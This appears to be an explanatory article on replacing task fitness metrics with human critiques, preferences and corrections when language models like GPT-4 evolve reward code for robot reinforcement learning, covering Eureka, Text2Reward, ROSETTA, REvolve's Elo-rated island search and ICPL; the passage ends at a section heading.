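# Human feedback instead of a task metric when language models evolve reward functions

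## What does a fitness metric do in reward evolution, and what changes when a person replaces it?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts in an environment, usually a simulator, receives a number after each action, and changes its behaviour to increase the total. The trained controller, called a policy, maps observations to actions. The numbers come from a reward function that somebody has to write, which is slow work even for specialists. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the results were sub-optimal.

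In reward evolution, a language model writes a batch of reward functions as short programs, and reinforcement learning trains a policy on each. The model then revises the program behind the best policy, and the cycle repeats for several rounds. Most systems identify the best policy with a fitness metric, a hand-written program that scores a trained policy on the task. In a smaller group of systems, people replace the metric. They watch the policies and comment on them, choose between them, or correct a robot while it moves.

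### A humanoid that should run

Take the simulated humanoid in IsaacGym, a robot simulator. At every time step the policy receives 108 numbers, among them the height of the torso, its velocity and the positions of the joints, and it returns 21 numbers that drive the joints. The task is to run as fast as possible. One reward function that the language model GPT-4 wrote for this task adds two terms:

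R = exp(v) + exp(h)

Here v is the forward velocity and h is the height of the torso, so the humanoid earns reward for moving forward and staying upright. Reward code is a reward function written as a program, and a reward component is one term in the sum. A rollout is a recording of the policy running after training, which people usually watch as a video.

A high total of R does not guarantee good running. The velocity term grows exponentially, so a humanoid that lunges and falls might collect more reward than one that jogs steadily. Judging how well the policy does the task therefore requires a separate measure, the fitness metric. For this humanoid, the metric is speed, measured as the distance gained since the previous step.

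### The reward design problem

The split between reward and fitness goes back to Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, and the analogy behind it is biological. An animal's fitness is its reproductive success, but the things it finds rewarding from moment to moment often have only a distant connection to that. Later work on language models writes the reward design problem as a tuple:

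P = ⟨M, ℛ, π, F⟩

The world model M consists of the possible states, the possible actions, and a transition function that gives the next state when the agent takes an action. ℛ is the set of all reward functions, and π_R is the policy produced by training on a reward function R. The fitness function F takes a policy and returns one number. The goal is to find the R in ℛ for which F(π_R) is highest. In the version for language models, R must be code, and the task is given as a sentence of text.

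Reward evolution nests one search inside another. The inner search is ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to maximise the reward R. The outer search changes R to maximise the fitness metric F, and it can measure F only by training a policy, running it and scoring the result. *R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses its metric to select rewards and never shows it to the inner learner.

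A separate reward R is useful because F can measure a finished policy well and still be useless for training one. Suppose a robot arm has to open a cabinet, and F is 1 if the cabinet has opened past a set point and 0 otherwise. An untrained policy moves erratically and practically never opens the cabinet, so its attempts all score 0 and training has no basis for favoring one over another. When Chang and colleagues trained on this success signal alone, the policy scored 0.00. Training on the benchmark's own hand-written reward gave 0.12, and training on the reward that their search found gave 1.00.

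### Eureka's automatic loop

Eureka, the system of Ma, Liang and colleagues, is the model for most later work. One round goes as follows.

1. GPT-4 receives the task description, the part of the simulator's source code that defines the observations, and some general tips on writing rewards. It gets no example rewards for the task.
2. It writes 16 pieces of reward code independently of each other. Some crash, but in every environment tested the first 16 included at least one that ran.
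3. Reinforcement learning trains one policy on each working piece of code, always with the same algorithm and settings. The code and its policy together make up a candidate.
4. The program computes F for each policy and keeps the candidate with the highest score in the round.
5. The program writes a reward reflection, a text summary of how each reward component and F moved during training, adds it to the prompt together with the winning code, and requests 16 new versions.

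Eureka makes five independent runs per task. Each run has five rounds and produces 80 pieces of reward code, for a total of 400 per task. One run took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, and nobody had to watch any rollouts.

The humanoid task is an example of step 5. The reflection for the reward above listed ten snapshots of each quantity. During training, the velocity component climbed from 1.05 to 204.21 and F rose from −0.05 to 3.67, while the posture component stayed between 3.02 and 3.33. Eureka's prompt includes advice to rescale, rewrite or discard a component whose values stay nearly constant, and to rescale one that is much larger than the rest. GPT-4 identified the posture component as nearly constant. It divided v by 5 and h by 10 inside the exponentials and added a penalty for large joint commands. Going by the logged values, this shrinks the velocity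 term from about 200 to about 3, much closer to the posture term, which ends up a little above 1. The score rose from 3.79 to 4.37, though some of that gain may be luck, since Eureka trains each intermediate candidate only once and carries forward the best of a batch.

### Three jobs for one number

F does three different things in this loop, and it helps to keep them apart before putting a person in its place.

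The fitness metric, F, is used to select among candidate reward functions. At the end of each round, the candidate with the highest F becomes the parent of the next 16, and the others are discarded.

The fitness metric F also informs the next edit, because its values appear in the reflection. But F offers little guidance, since you can't tell from a score of 3.79 whether the humanoid is too slow or keeps falling over. Most of the useful detail came from the traces of the reward components. When Ma, Liang and colleagues cut the reflection down to the snapshots of F alone, the average score on the IsaacGym tasks fell by 28.6%, with bigger losses on robots that have more joints to control.

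The fitness metric also determines the final output, which can differ from the candidate selected for the next prompt. Eureka builds each new prompt on the best candidate of the latest round, even if an earlier round produced a better one, but it keeps a separate record of the best candidate so far and outputs that one at the end. Chang and colleagues regard building only on the latest round as a flaw, since a bad round then makes the next one worse. Their system keeps a pool of the five best rewards from all rounds and admits a new one only if it scores higher than the worst in the pool.

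Different judges can handle selection and feedback. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) divided the jobs this way for a racing game in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, compared the trained drivers in pairs and picked the best one in each round. A person then watched only that driver and wrote a comment for the next prompt. The final driver stayed within the limits for collisions and time off the track in all ten runs. When a language model wrote the comments instead, with selection unchanged, it did so in only three of ten. The commenter was one of the researchers, so this is a favourable case, but the comparison does isolate the effect of feedback. Selection by a machine worked tolerably, and the person's comments made the difference.

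When a person replaces F, the feedback can include a reason as well as a verdict. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) defines F as a function that takes rollouts and returns a number and a piece of text, both of which come from people who have watched the videos. Replacing F also limits how many policies can be judged. A program can score 400 policies with almost no effort, but the effort of human judges grows with every candidate, which Ma, Subramanian and colleagues think largely defeats the purpose of an automated search. Designers therefore have to shrink the search or limit what they show to people. Eureka's own variant with human critiques, for example, trains one candidate per round instead of 16.

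### Is a good metric as hard to write as the reward?

Hazra and colleagues offer a reason beyond convenience to give up F despite that drawback. They call Eureka's reliance on F a "chicken-and-egg dilemma" because anyone able to design a good fitness metric could arguably have designed a good reward just as easily. If so, the user has done most of the work before Eureka starts. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues say more cautiously that the metric is not necessarily simpler to design than the reward. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, agree that Eureka moves the user's effort into defining F, but instead of human judges they use a language model to derive the metrics from a description of the system and the task.

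The argument can be tested on tasks for which the literature contains both a metric and an expert reward. In one of them, a simulated five-fingered hand has to unlatch a door and pull it open. The metric in *REvolve* depends only on whether the door opened and after how many steps. A policy scores 1 if it opens the door within 50 steps, the score falls linearly to 0.5 at 400 steps, and a policy that never opens the door scores 0. The expert reward has four parts, each with weights that somebody had to choose: a term for the distance between palm and handle, a term for the hinge angle, a penalty for fast joint movements, and bonuses at three stages of opening. Hazra and colleagues name dexterous manipulation as a domain where their dilemma is most severe, but it hardly applies to this task, because recognising an open door is much easier than rewarding the steps towards opening one.

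Experts have also written poor rewards when they had a clear success check. The cabinet reward that scored 0.12 is one example. Another comes from a task where two robot hands pour water from a kettle into a bucket. The benchmark's own reward led to success 11% of the time, and one round of revision by Eureka raised that to 91%. Eureka's rewards beat the experts' on 83% of 29 tasks. Ma, Liang and colleagues suspect that people generally know which variables matter but are worse at turning them into a reward. Gaps this large should be rare if writing F were as hard as writing R.

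The kettle task also shows that a binary check, though easy to write, is easy to get slightly wrong. Its metric checks whether the spout is within 0.05 units of the bucket but doesn't check for water, so a policy that holds the kettle in the right place without tipping it would count as a success.

The argument is much stronger for driving. The driving metric F in *REvolve* gives −1 for a collision. Otherwise, as long as the car stays within outer limits, F averages a score for keeping to a band of speeds and a score for staying close to the planned path. The expert reward also has speed and position terms, plus terms for distance to obstacles and smooth steering, so whoever wrote F had already written about half of the reward. F has no term for smoothness, although smooth driving is one of the prompt's requirements. F was still useful for choosing the expert reward's weights. The researchers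 tried 17 sets of weights on the same four components, and the scores ranged from 0.256 to 0.653.

A metric is even harder to write for racing, because the language model's task in Gran Turismo was to win while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship, which human experts normally judge. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues needed numerical proxies to report results. Time spent touching other cars seemed a natural proxy for sportsmanship, but some drivers gained an advantage from illegal shortcuts, so the researchers also had to count time off the track. They had to patch their metrics just as reward designers patch reward functions.

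The dilemma is real when a policy's quality depends on how it behaves along the way, but weak when a final state can be checked. Running falls in between. Speed is easy to measure and is also the main reward component, but the metric doesn't reflect whether the gait looks safe or natural, so Eureka tried human critiques on the humanoid.

*EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) still uses automatic metrics. It evolves rewards for a robot crossing a crowd and judges the results by rates of success, collision and timeout. Compared with an earlier hand-designed reward, success rose from 89.35% to 93.22% and collisions fell from 7.88% to 4.47%. But the robot also spent a larger share of its time in places where people were about to walk, a secondary measure in the paper that rose from 4.18 to 7.71. For that reason, a pedestrian might well have preferred the robot trained with the hand-designed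 reward.

### Which jobs people take over

People can replace the fitness metric F through three channels, including critiques and preferences. In a critique, a person watches a rollout and writes a comment that goes into the next prompt. Eureka's human variant and Text2Reward both work this way, and Hazra and colleagues describe Text2Reward as producing a single reward function per round. To give a preference, a person picks the best of two or more rollouts. *REvolve* turns many such choices into a rating for each policy.

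Language to Rewards is a different kind of system, in which a person can correct reward parameters live. A language model sets the numbers in reward terms that engineers have prepared, such as the torso's target height. The robot then moves by model-predictive control, which means it repeatedly plans a short sequence of actions in a simulator, executes the first and plans again. Because no policy has to be trained, a person can ask for a change and see the effect almost at once.

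| Human channel | Selects candidates | Informs the next edit | Decides the final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique (Eureka's human variant, Text2Reward) | No, a round has only one candidate | Yes, through the written comment | Only by accepting a result and stopping |
| Preference (*REvolve*) | Yes, through ratings built from the choices | Barely, since a bare choice gives no reason; *REvolve* adds comments that people tick from a list | Yes, the highest rating wins |
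| Live parameter correction (Language to Rewards) | No, there is one set of parameters at a time | Yes, the request leads straight to new parameter values | Only by accepting the motion and stopping |

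## How do written critiques of a video change the reward code?

A critique loop keeps Eureka's cycle of writing reward code, training a policy and rewriting the code, but replaces the numbers in the prompt with a person's comment. After each training run, a rater (a person who judges policies during the search) watches a rollout and writes down what is wrong with it. The language model then gets the comment and the current code.

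A rater's comment affects the policy only if the language model turns it into a quantity that training can raise or lower, so comparing the reward code before and after each comment shows what the comment did. Ma and colleagues published a complete conversation between a rater and the language model for Eureka, with five versions of a reward function and the four comments between them.

### Four comments on a running humanoid

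As in the previous section, the task is to make a simulated humanoid run as fast as possible. GPT-4's first reward function had four terms. It rewarded forward velocity, penalized energy use and joints at the limit of their range, and replaced the whole reward with a fixed penalty if the torso tipped over. The trained humanoid leapt forward out of a squat, which none of these terms ruled out.

| New version | What the rater wrote about the previous one | What GPT-4 changed |
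|---|---|---|
| 2 | It resembles a "forward squat jump" and should resemble running | Added a bonus for alternating legs, a penalty for having both feet off the ground and a bonus for an upright torso |
| 3 | It "looks like duck walk", with alternating legs but a very low torso | Doubled the upright bonus, cut the reward to −1 whenever the torso is below a height of 1.0, and added the height itself as a bonus |
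| 4 | The robot is "hopping on one of its foot" | Added a penalty for unequal use of the legs, cut the reward to −1 when the torso rotates fast, and dropped both height terms |
| 5 | The low-torso penalty has gone; "could you just add it back in?" | Restored that penalty |

The feedback loop worked well on the duck walk, in which the humanoid waddled in a crouch with a straight back. Version 2 of the reward had a bonus for an upright torso, but the bonus was based on tilt, so this gait earned the full bonus. The rater saw that the torso was low. No term in the code measured height, and GPT-4 added two height terms.

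Other edits match their labels poorly. The bonus for alternating legs is the absolute difference between two joint positions at a single moment, |a − b|, which a humanoid can earn by holding one pose. The penalty for unequal use of the legs is |a + b − 1| for the same two joints, which is zero whenever the positions add up to 1, regardless of how much each leg is used. The term for having both feet off the ground uses two observation entries that, according to the simulator code in the same paper, hold joint forces; the force-sensor readings come later in the list. The rater reported alternating legs after version 2, but the bonus for alternating legs may have contributed little to that change.

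The rater based the last comment on the code of version 4 rather than the video. They noticed that GPT-4 had dropped the low-torso penalty and asked for it back. GPT-4 had also dropped the height bonus, but the rater didn't mention it and it stayed out. A rater with only the video might not have noticed the missing penalty until the duck walk returned. GPT-4 also seems to have had more context than in Eureka's automatic loop, which keeps only the latest reward and its reflection in the prompt. GPT-4's final reply mentions the duck walk from three versions earlier, so the prompt evidently still held the older messages.

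With one candidate per round, the conversation required only five policies. The researchers wrote the comments themselves and kept them colloquial so that giving feedback would need no expertise. The first three comments fit that description, but the fourth does not. Twenty students later compared the resulting policy with Eureka's automatic one, and most preferred the policy shaped by the comments. However, this was one conversation about one task, and Ma and colleagues do not report repeating it with a different rater.

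### Stacking cubes without seeing the code

*TEXT2REWARD* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) kept the rater further from the code. The user sees a rollout video and the learning curve, a plot of results over training, but never the program. The user then describes what the trained robot does and what should improve. These descriptions fill two slots in the next prompt, which asks GPT-4 to reconsider which steps are missing or wrong. Here too the researchers played the user. They didn't look at the code, but unlike a layperson, they knew what reward code tends to look like. The paper plots its learning curves for this kind of task as success rates, so the user probably saw a task metric as well as the video.

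In the main test, Stack Cube, a robot arm must pick up cube A, set it on cube B and let go. In the paper's printed conversation, the first version of the reward gives 5 points per time step once the stack is finished. Until then, each step earns up to 1 point for having the gripper near cube A, 1 for gripping it, and up to 1 for holding it close to the top of cube B. A robot that holds the cube in place therefore collects close to 3 points per step. If it lets go at the wrong moment, it loses about 2 of those points, and it earns the 5 only if the release leaves cube A stacked on cube B. The trained robot placed cube A on cube B but didn't let go.

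The rater reported this and asked for the robot to release the cube after stacking it. GPT-4 split the success bonus into 5 points for a stable stack and 5 more once the gripper has let go, and added a 3-point penalty for gripping a cube that is already in place. After that the robot succeeded only some of the time, and the rater wrote, "Please write denser reward to complete the task more stably." A dense reward gives guidance at every step and not only at the end. A layperson would be unlikely to use the term, and the advice doesn't say where the failures happened.

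GPT-4 had to guess, and it made several changes at once. It added points for keeping hold of a cube that isn't yet in place, and for moving an empty gripper towards the top of cube B, even though the robot should be fetching cube A. It also added a bonus for opening the gripper, but the robot can never earn it because that branch of the code runs only while the robot is gripping the cube. A user who sees only videos can't notice this mistake.

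Xie and colleagues started the procedure from six pieces of reward code written by GPT-4. It wrote three from the instruction and a description of the environment (zero-shot), and three with an example reward from another task as well (few-shot). Each piece of code went through two rounds of feedback. With the few-shot code, the success rate rose from zero to about one, and training also became faster. With the zero-shot code, the improvement was much smaller.

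The structure of the first draft probably explains the difference. Few-shot code tended to split a task into stages with conditional statements, as its example did, while zero-shot code tended to add everything into one sum. A request to release the cube after stacking it concerns a single stage, so it is easy to act on if the code already has that stage. Stages also matter for training. When Xie and colleagues removed the conditional statements from expert-written rewards, the stripped rewards performed comparably to zero-shot code on three simple tasks but failed on three harder ones. They suggest that the language model could lay out the stages first and then fill in the terms with the user, but they leave that to future work.

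Three starts per setting is a small sample. No comparison group had GPT-4 rewrite the code without a comment, so part of the gain could come from the extra attempt alone. The Gran Turismo experiment is stronger on this point because it compared human comments with a language model's.

### What a comment carries that a score does not

In Text2Reward's other human-feedback experiment, the instruction was to make the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, lie down, which it can do either way up. The researchers judged that it already lay down in 98 of 100 rollouts with rewards GPT-4 wrote without any feedback. After watching the result, the user commented that the torso should be "top down, not bottom up", and GPT-4 rewrote the code. The policy trained with the new code lay the way the user wanted.

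A score for lying down would have separated those two poses only if somebody had thought of the difference beforehand, but the user only had to see the wrong one. Xie and colleagues give a similar hypothetical case, in which somebody asks a robot to open a cabinet without mentioning the handle. The robot could open it by pulling at the edge of the door, but this may damage the furniture and the robot. The user can then ask it to use the handle, which they might never have thought to write down.

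Raters can also use comments to point out what the code lacks. Eureka's reward reflection covers only the task metric F and the existing reward terms, and the humanoid leapt out of a squat because a term was missing. When the rater named the motion, GPT-4 could use its knowledge of running, such as the fact that the legs alternate, to propose new terms.

More direct evidence for the value of a reason comes from a related method, in which a neural network learns the reward from people's choices between pairs of rollouts. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang et al., 2026) lets people attach a reason to a choice. A choice alone fits many explanations, since the preferred robot may have avoided a collision and also happened to move more slowly. If the person adds "because it avoids collisions", the method converts the phrase into a vector with a language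 encoder and uses it to ground the preference in that reason. The reward model was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the baselines when conditions differed from training, and policies on new tasks did up to twice as well. These are best-case results for a learned network rather than reward code, but a language model faces the same ambiguity when it has to revise a program after a verdict with no reason attached.

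### Hired raters and changing requests

Several later systems use verbal feedback that doesn't come from a person. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, lists CARD among Eureka's successors. CARD refines reward code with feedback computed from trajectories and doesn't train a policy in every round. In *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (2025), a vision-language model watches the video of a simulated body and writes the critique. Its prompt includes the reward terms and their weights, which Text2Reward doesn't give its human critic.

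In *ROSETTA*, Srivastava, Wang and colleagues hired annotators through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. The annotators watched a simulated robot arm handle balls, cubes and household objects, and wrote what they wanted changed in their own words. One wanted the arm to "go slower, that's stressful to watch". Besides correcting the robot, annotators could change the task halfway through a conversation, for example by asking for a different stacking order.

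Comments like these are hard for a code-writing model to use directly, so ROSETTA processes them in three steps. GPT-4o first rewrites the comment so that it makes sense on its own, using images from the rollout and the earlier requests. In one conversation, an annotator had asked for the robot to start further back and later wrote "no, get it to the center." GPT-4o rewrote this to say that the robot had failed to push the ball to the center of the target and should do so while still starting further back. GPT-4o then plans the reward as a series of stages. Finally, o1-mini writes the code and revises it using a checklist of reward-design advice. The system trains policies on up to three variants of the code per attempt, and the annotator picks a favourite.

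The study covered 116 comments in 35 conversations of two to four comments each. Annotators were more satisfied with the new policy than with the old one after 86% of their comments. The average success rate was 87%, but success here means meeting a condition that the language model wrote into the code, and people often disagreed with that condition. Annotators chose the policy with the highest success rate only 66% of the time. One annotator, who wanted the robot to push a ball to a place next to a bin instead of picking it up, chose a policy that gave the ball a gentle, ineffectual push and had a success rate of zero over policies that picked the ball up and put it in the right place. Srivastava and colleagues concluded that the pushing mattered more to this person than the ball's position, though the comment hadn't made that clear.

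The ROSETTA paper also tests Eureka and Text2Reward on human comments, with the same annotators choosing among the resulting videos. The three methods did about equally well when a comment corrected the robot on an unchanged task, but ROSETTA did much better when the comment changed the task. Each method got only one round, which suits ROSETTA, designed for immediate adaptation, more than the other two, which expect several rounds on a fixed goal. For plain corrections, at least, their simple loop seems to work with raters who didn't invent it.

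### Where critiques go wrong

Unclear wording is the most obvious weakness. GPT-4 at least attempted a change when asked for a "denser reward", but in ROSETTA, a common failure was that the language model mostly ignored an unusually phrased comment and returned the old reward almost unchanged. The new policy can then have a high success rate because it does the old task well. The rewriting step reduces the problem. When Srivastava and colleagues removed that step, the satisfaction score for comments that depend on context fell from 80% to 68%.

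A clear comment can still ask for something that the reward code cannot express. Eureka's prompt forbids GPT-4 from introducing input variables that the simulator doesn't provide, so GPT-4 has to translate a complaint about an unnatural gait into joint angles, velocities and forces. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that when the available variables miss an important aspect of the task, the reward is precise but still misaligned with what people wanted. Requests for a sequence of actions are also hard to express. ROSETTA's reward functions have little or no access to the history of a rollout, so its annotators were told to avoid requests such as pausing the gripper 2 cm above a ball and then continuing down. The best policies for that request stopped above the ball and stayed there.

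Raters can also miss faults in the existing code, because they can only react to what the video shows. In one ROSETTA conversation, the code set the gripper's target 0.1 metres above the apple it was supposed to pick up. The first policy learned the task anyway, partly by luck, so the video didn't reveal the error. The language model kept the error in the next version of the code, and the policy trained on it never lowered the gripper far enough.

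Reward code also tends to grow. Eureka's humanoid reward started with four terms and ended with ten, including several that don't measure what their names describe. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) reports a related problem for learned rewards. Five people with little or no experience of robots watched a simulated arm and typed corrections, and the robot updated its reward after each one. The paper's method, FLEX, learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence and maintained its performance, while the baselines got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features. The participants saw the goal motion next to the current one, which made their task easier than judging a gait from scratch. The experiments described here don't test whether long critique conversations degrade reward code in the same way.

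Finally, a loop with one rater and one candidate per round has no second opinion and no alternative candidate. Version 4 of the humanoid reward had lost a useful term, but it still became the basis for version 5 because there was no other version 4 to choose. The rater also can't tell whether a bad gait comes from the new code or from an unlucky training run. *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead collected ratings and optional comments from many viewers of a Pepper robot, and a language model condensed the comments on each gesture into one description for the next prompt. That system writes gesture code, not rewards, but the same pooling would work for reward code. Pooling makes the feedback less dependent on one person's taste, though a summary can omit a fault that only one viewer noticed.

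## How do preferences between policies steer the search?

A critique loop with one candidate per round has to build on that candidate, even if it is bad. In REvolve, Hazra and colleagues train 16 candidates per generation and have people choose between them. In-Context Preference Learning (ICPL) trains six per round and has one person pick the best and the worst.

When a rater picks one policy over another without giving a reason, the choice can influence the next reward code in only two ways. First, it can decide which code the language model revises. Second, if the model sees the winning code next to the losing code, it can try to work out what the rater liked. The first certainly happens. It is harder to tell whether the model also infers anything from the choices, but ICPL's experiments provide direct evidence on this.

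### How REvolve breeds reward code

The task is to drive a simulated car through a city for 1,000 time steps without crashing. GPT-4 writes 16 pieces of reward code, reinforcement learning trains a policy on each, and raters judge the results. The program then spreads the 16 candidates at random over 13 sub-populations, or islands. To produce a new candidate, it goes through these steps:

1. It chooses between mutation and crossover with equal probability.
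2. It draws an island, with better odds for islands whose members have a higher average rating. From that island it draws one parent for a mutation or two for a crossover, again with better odds for higher ratings.
3. GPT-4 receives the parents' code and the raters' feedback on them. For a mutation, it changes one reward component. For a crossover, it combines the best components of both parents.
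4. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the new code, which takes about 50 hours.
5. Raters judge the new policy. If its rating is at least the average of its parents' island, the candidate joins that island. Otherwise the program drops it.

Each generation adds at most 16 candidates in this way, and a candidate occasionally migrates to another island. Hazra and colleagues ran five generations in the first version of their paper and seven in the later one. At the end, REvolve returns the highest-rated policy across all islands.

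All of Eureka's later code descends from one early program, and a flaw in that program's structure can trap the search. Separate islands keep several lines of descent going to guard against this. The survival rule is lenient for the same reason. If an island holds two candidates rated 1520 and 1560, a newcomer rated 1545 gets in because it beats their average of 1540, even though the island already has a higher-rated candidate.

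The islands start out very small, though. If 16 candidates are placed on 13 islands at random, three or four islands will usually be empty and only four or five will have two or more members. Crossover needs two parents from the same island, so at first it is impossible on most islands. On an island with a single member, that member's rating is the island's average, so a child survives only if it is rated at least as high as its parent. In its early generations, REvolve therefore resembles several greedy searches running in parallel more than a single population that mixes.

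Hazra and colleagues give an example of each operation. In the mutation example, the parent's smoothness component depended on how fast the car was turning, and GPT-4 replaced this with the average change in steering. The old version reduced the reward in every bend, even when the car took it well. The new version mostly penalized jerky steering.

In the crossover, one parent gave −1 for a collision and the other gave −100. The child combined the −100 penalty with the speed and distance components of the milder parent. The larger penalty matters because the code clips the total reward to the range from −1 to 1. The speed component can add as much as 1, so under the milder parent, a car that hit something at the right speed could get about 0 for that step. With the −100 penalty, the total for a collision is always −1.

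### From video clips to Elo ratings

Raters watched two clips of 30 to 40 seconds, each from a different policy, and picked the better one or called a tie. In each generation, ten raters judged 20 pairs each, for 200 comparisons. Hazra and colleagues asked for choices instead of marks out of ten because marks depend more on the individual rater. Two people may agree on which car drove better but give it different marks.

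The raters also tick boxes to mark aspects of the driving as satisfactory or in need of improvement. A template turns the ticks into text, which goes into GPT-4's prompt when that candidate becomes a parent. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), an overview of such systems, describes this feedback as human critiques. The term overstates what raters can express, because the boxes cover only the complaints that the designers anticipated. For example, the Text2Reward user who wanted the Ant to lie the other way up could not have requested that by ticking boxes unless one of them described it.

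The choices become fitness scores through the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for ranking chess players. Every policy starts at 1500. Before policy A meets policy B, their ratings R_A and R_B give A an expected score:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

After the comparison, A's rating changes according to how far the actual score S_A differed from the expected one:

new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A), with K = 32

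S_A is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The constant K sets how far a single result can move a rating.

Suppose two new policies meet. Both have 1500 points, so each has an expected score of 0.5. The winner gains 32 × 0.5 = 16 points and goes to 1516, and the loser drops to 1484. The winner then meets an older policy rated 1600, against which its expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(84/400)), or about 0.38. If it wins again, it gains 32 × 0.62, about 20 points, and reaches 1536. If it had tied, it would have gained about 4 points, because a tie with a stronger opponent is better than expected. If it had lost, it would have lost about 12.

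A rating therefore measures a policy only relative to the others in the comparisons. The winner gains what the loser gives up, so the average of a closed group stays at 1500. If policies were compared only within their own generation, every generation would average 1500 no matter how much the driving had improved. A mediocre car from the first generation might then be rated 1580 after beating cars that crash, while a much better car from the sixth might be rated 1480 after losing to excellent ones. Under the survival rule, the program would keep the better car out of the older one's island.

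REvolve avoids this by pairing new policies with old ones. Raters don't have to compare every pair, because comparing a new policy with an old one also gives indirect evidence of how it ranks against the policies that the old one has already been compared with. But if only a few pairs link two generations, a couple of odd judgments can raise or lower the ratings of the whole new generation. For the same reason, Hazra and colleagues warn against comparing ratings from separate searches, such as REvolve's and Eureka's, unless raters have seen their policies side by side.

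The average fitness of an island cannot fall when a candidate joins, because the candidate's score must be at least the average. It can fall later if the old members keep playing, although Hazra and colleagues state that it can only rise. For example, three straight losses to a newcomer that started at 1500 would take a policy from 1600 to about 1544 and lower its island's average. This is harmless, and even useful, since the threshold for joining should reflect how the old policies compare with the current ones.

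The program also uses the ratings to pick parents, and their effect depends on how it converts them into weights. If it used the raw ratings as weights, a policy rated 1600 would become a parent only 14% more often than one rated 1400, although its expected win rate against that policy under Elo is 76%. Most of the selection pressure would then come from the survival rule and very little from the choice of parents.

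### The signals that stay automatic

Hazra and colleagues list the fitness function as "not required" for REvolve on their conference slides. Human feedback replaces the score that decides which candidates survive, but not every automatic signal.

The crossover prompt includes the values of each reward component recorded during training, much like Eureka's reward reflection. GPT-4 can use these values regardless of how the raters judged the driving.

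GPT-4's task prompt also sets a target speed of 9.0 to 10.5 metres per second, or roughly 32 to 38 kilometres per hour. One of the printed reward functions aims for the midpoint, 9.75. The hand-written driving metric also scores the car on a band of speeds, so the prompt in effect included that part of the metric. Raters didn't have to teach the system how fast to drive, and feedback from a rater who preferred a slower car would have conflicted with the prompt.

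It is hard to say how much the human feedback contributed. A version called REvolve Auto keeps the islands but replaces the raters with the metric and automatic feedback, and it came close to the version with raters on the driving metric. Much of REvolve's lead over Eureka therefore seems to come from the evolutionary search, with or without human raters.

### The best and the worst of six

REvolve uses 200 comparisons per generation, which is a lot to ask of people. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tries to use far fewer. It starts from preference-based reinforcement learning, an older approach that trains a neural network on people's choices. The network has no initial knowledge of the task, so teaching a robot even to press a button can take more than 10,000 labelled comparisons. ICPL instead keeps the reward as code and puts the preferences in the language model's prompt, in the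 hope that the model has already learned most of what the network would have to learn.

In each round, the language model writes six pieces of reward code. The program has it rewrite any that crash until all six run, trains a policy on each and makes a video of each policy. A volunteer watches the six videos and enters the numbers of the best and the worst. The next prompt then contains:

- the code behind the best and the worst video, with the values of each reward component during training;
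- the same kind of trace for the winners of all earlier rounds;
- a description of what changed from each winner to the next, which a separate language model writes.

The prompt labels one piece of code as the good example and the other as the bad one, and instructs the model to modify the good one. After five rounds, the volunteer compares the five winners and picks the final policy.

Yu and colleagues count the human effort in pairwise comparisons so that they can set it against the older methods. Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, since each of the other five has to lose once. Finding the worst of the remaining five takes four more. That makes nine per round and 45 over five rounds, and picking the best of the five winners adds another four, for a total of 49. With k candidates per round and n rounds, the general formula is

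Q = 2n(k − 1) − 1

The count of 49 comparisons is more a convention than a description of what people do. A volunteer gives only 11 answers: a best and a worst in each round, and one final choice. In one session the paper describes, the volunteer first rejected two humanoids that were mostly spinning, then compared the speeds of the other four. Four of the 49 comparisons are also unnecessary because they identify the worst video of the last round, which no later prompt uses.

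Each round therefore gives the model very little information from the rater. The rater picks the best of six videos and the worst of the remaining five, so there are 30 possible answers. Everything else in the next batch of code has to come from the component traces and the language model's prior knowledge of robots.

### A jump with both legs

Yu and colleagues also tried to make a humanoid jump like a real person, a task for which they had no metric. Most commonly, the robot lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. It left the ground, so a height metric would probably have favoured this jump.

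In the first round, the volunteer passed over this jump and chose a video in which the robot seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never got off the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before it took off, and 17 of 20 other volunteers preferred its jump to one from a search without feedback. A person can select a failed attempt because it looks promising, but a metric can favor one for that reason only if someone has specified what counts as promising.

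The reward code from this run changed little. The first five versions add up the same four components, for moving upwards, staying in place horizontally, keeping contact forces low, and keeping the knees and ankles near their neutral position. Most edits changed a temperature, a constant that sets how sharply a component reacts. For contact forces, it went from 10 to 1, then to 5, 0.1 and 0.5. None of the components compares the left leg with the right. The jump that the volunteer wanted starts by bending the knees and ankles, which the fourth component discourages.

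The language model doesn't seem to have worked out that the volunteer cared about using both legs, or at least it never added a term for it. More likely, the volunteer kept choosing policies that happened to use both legs, and some settings of the four components produced such policies more often than others. However, the next round inherits the code and not the trained policy, so if a robot used both legs only because of a lucky training run, choosing its video doesn't pass that behavior on.

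The prompt's wording may be part of the reason. Yu and colleagues describe the aim as finding a reward that better explains the preferences. But the concrete tips in the prompt, which closely follow Eureka's, are about component values, so a model that follows them will adjust temperatures, as this one did. The prompt has no instruction to guess why the rater preferred one video.

### Does the model learn from the preferences?

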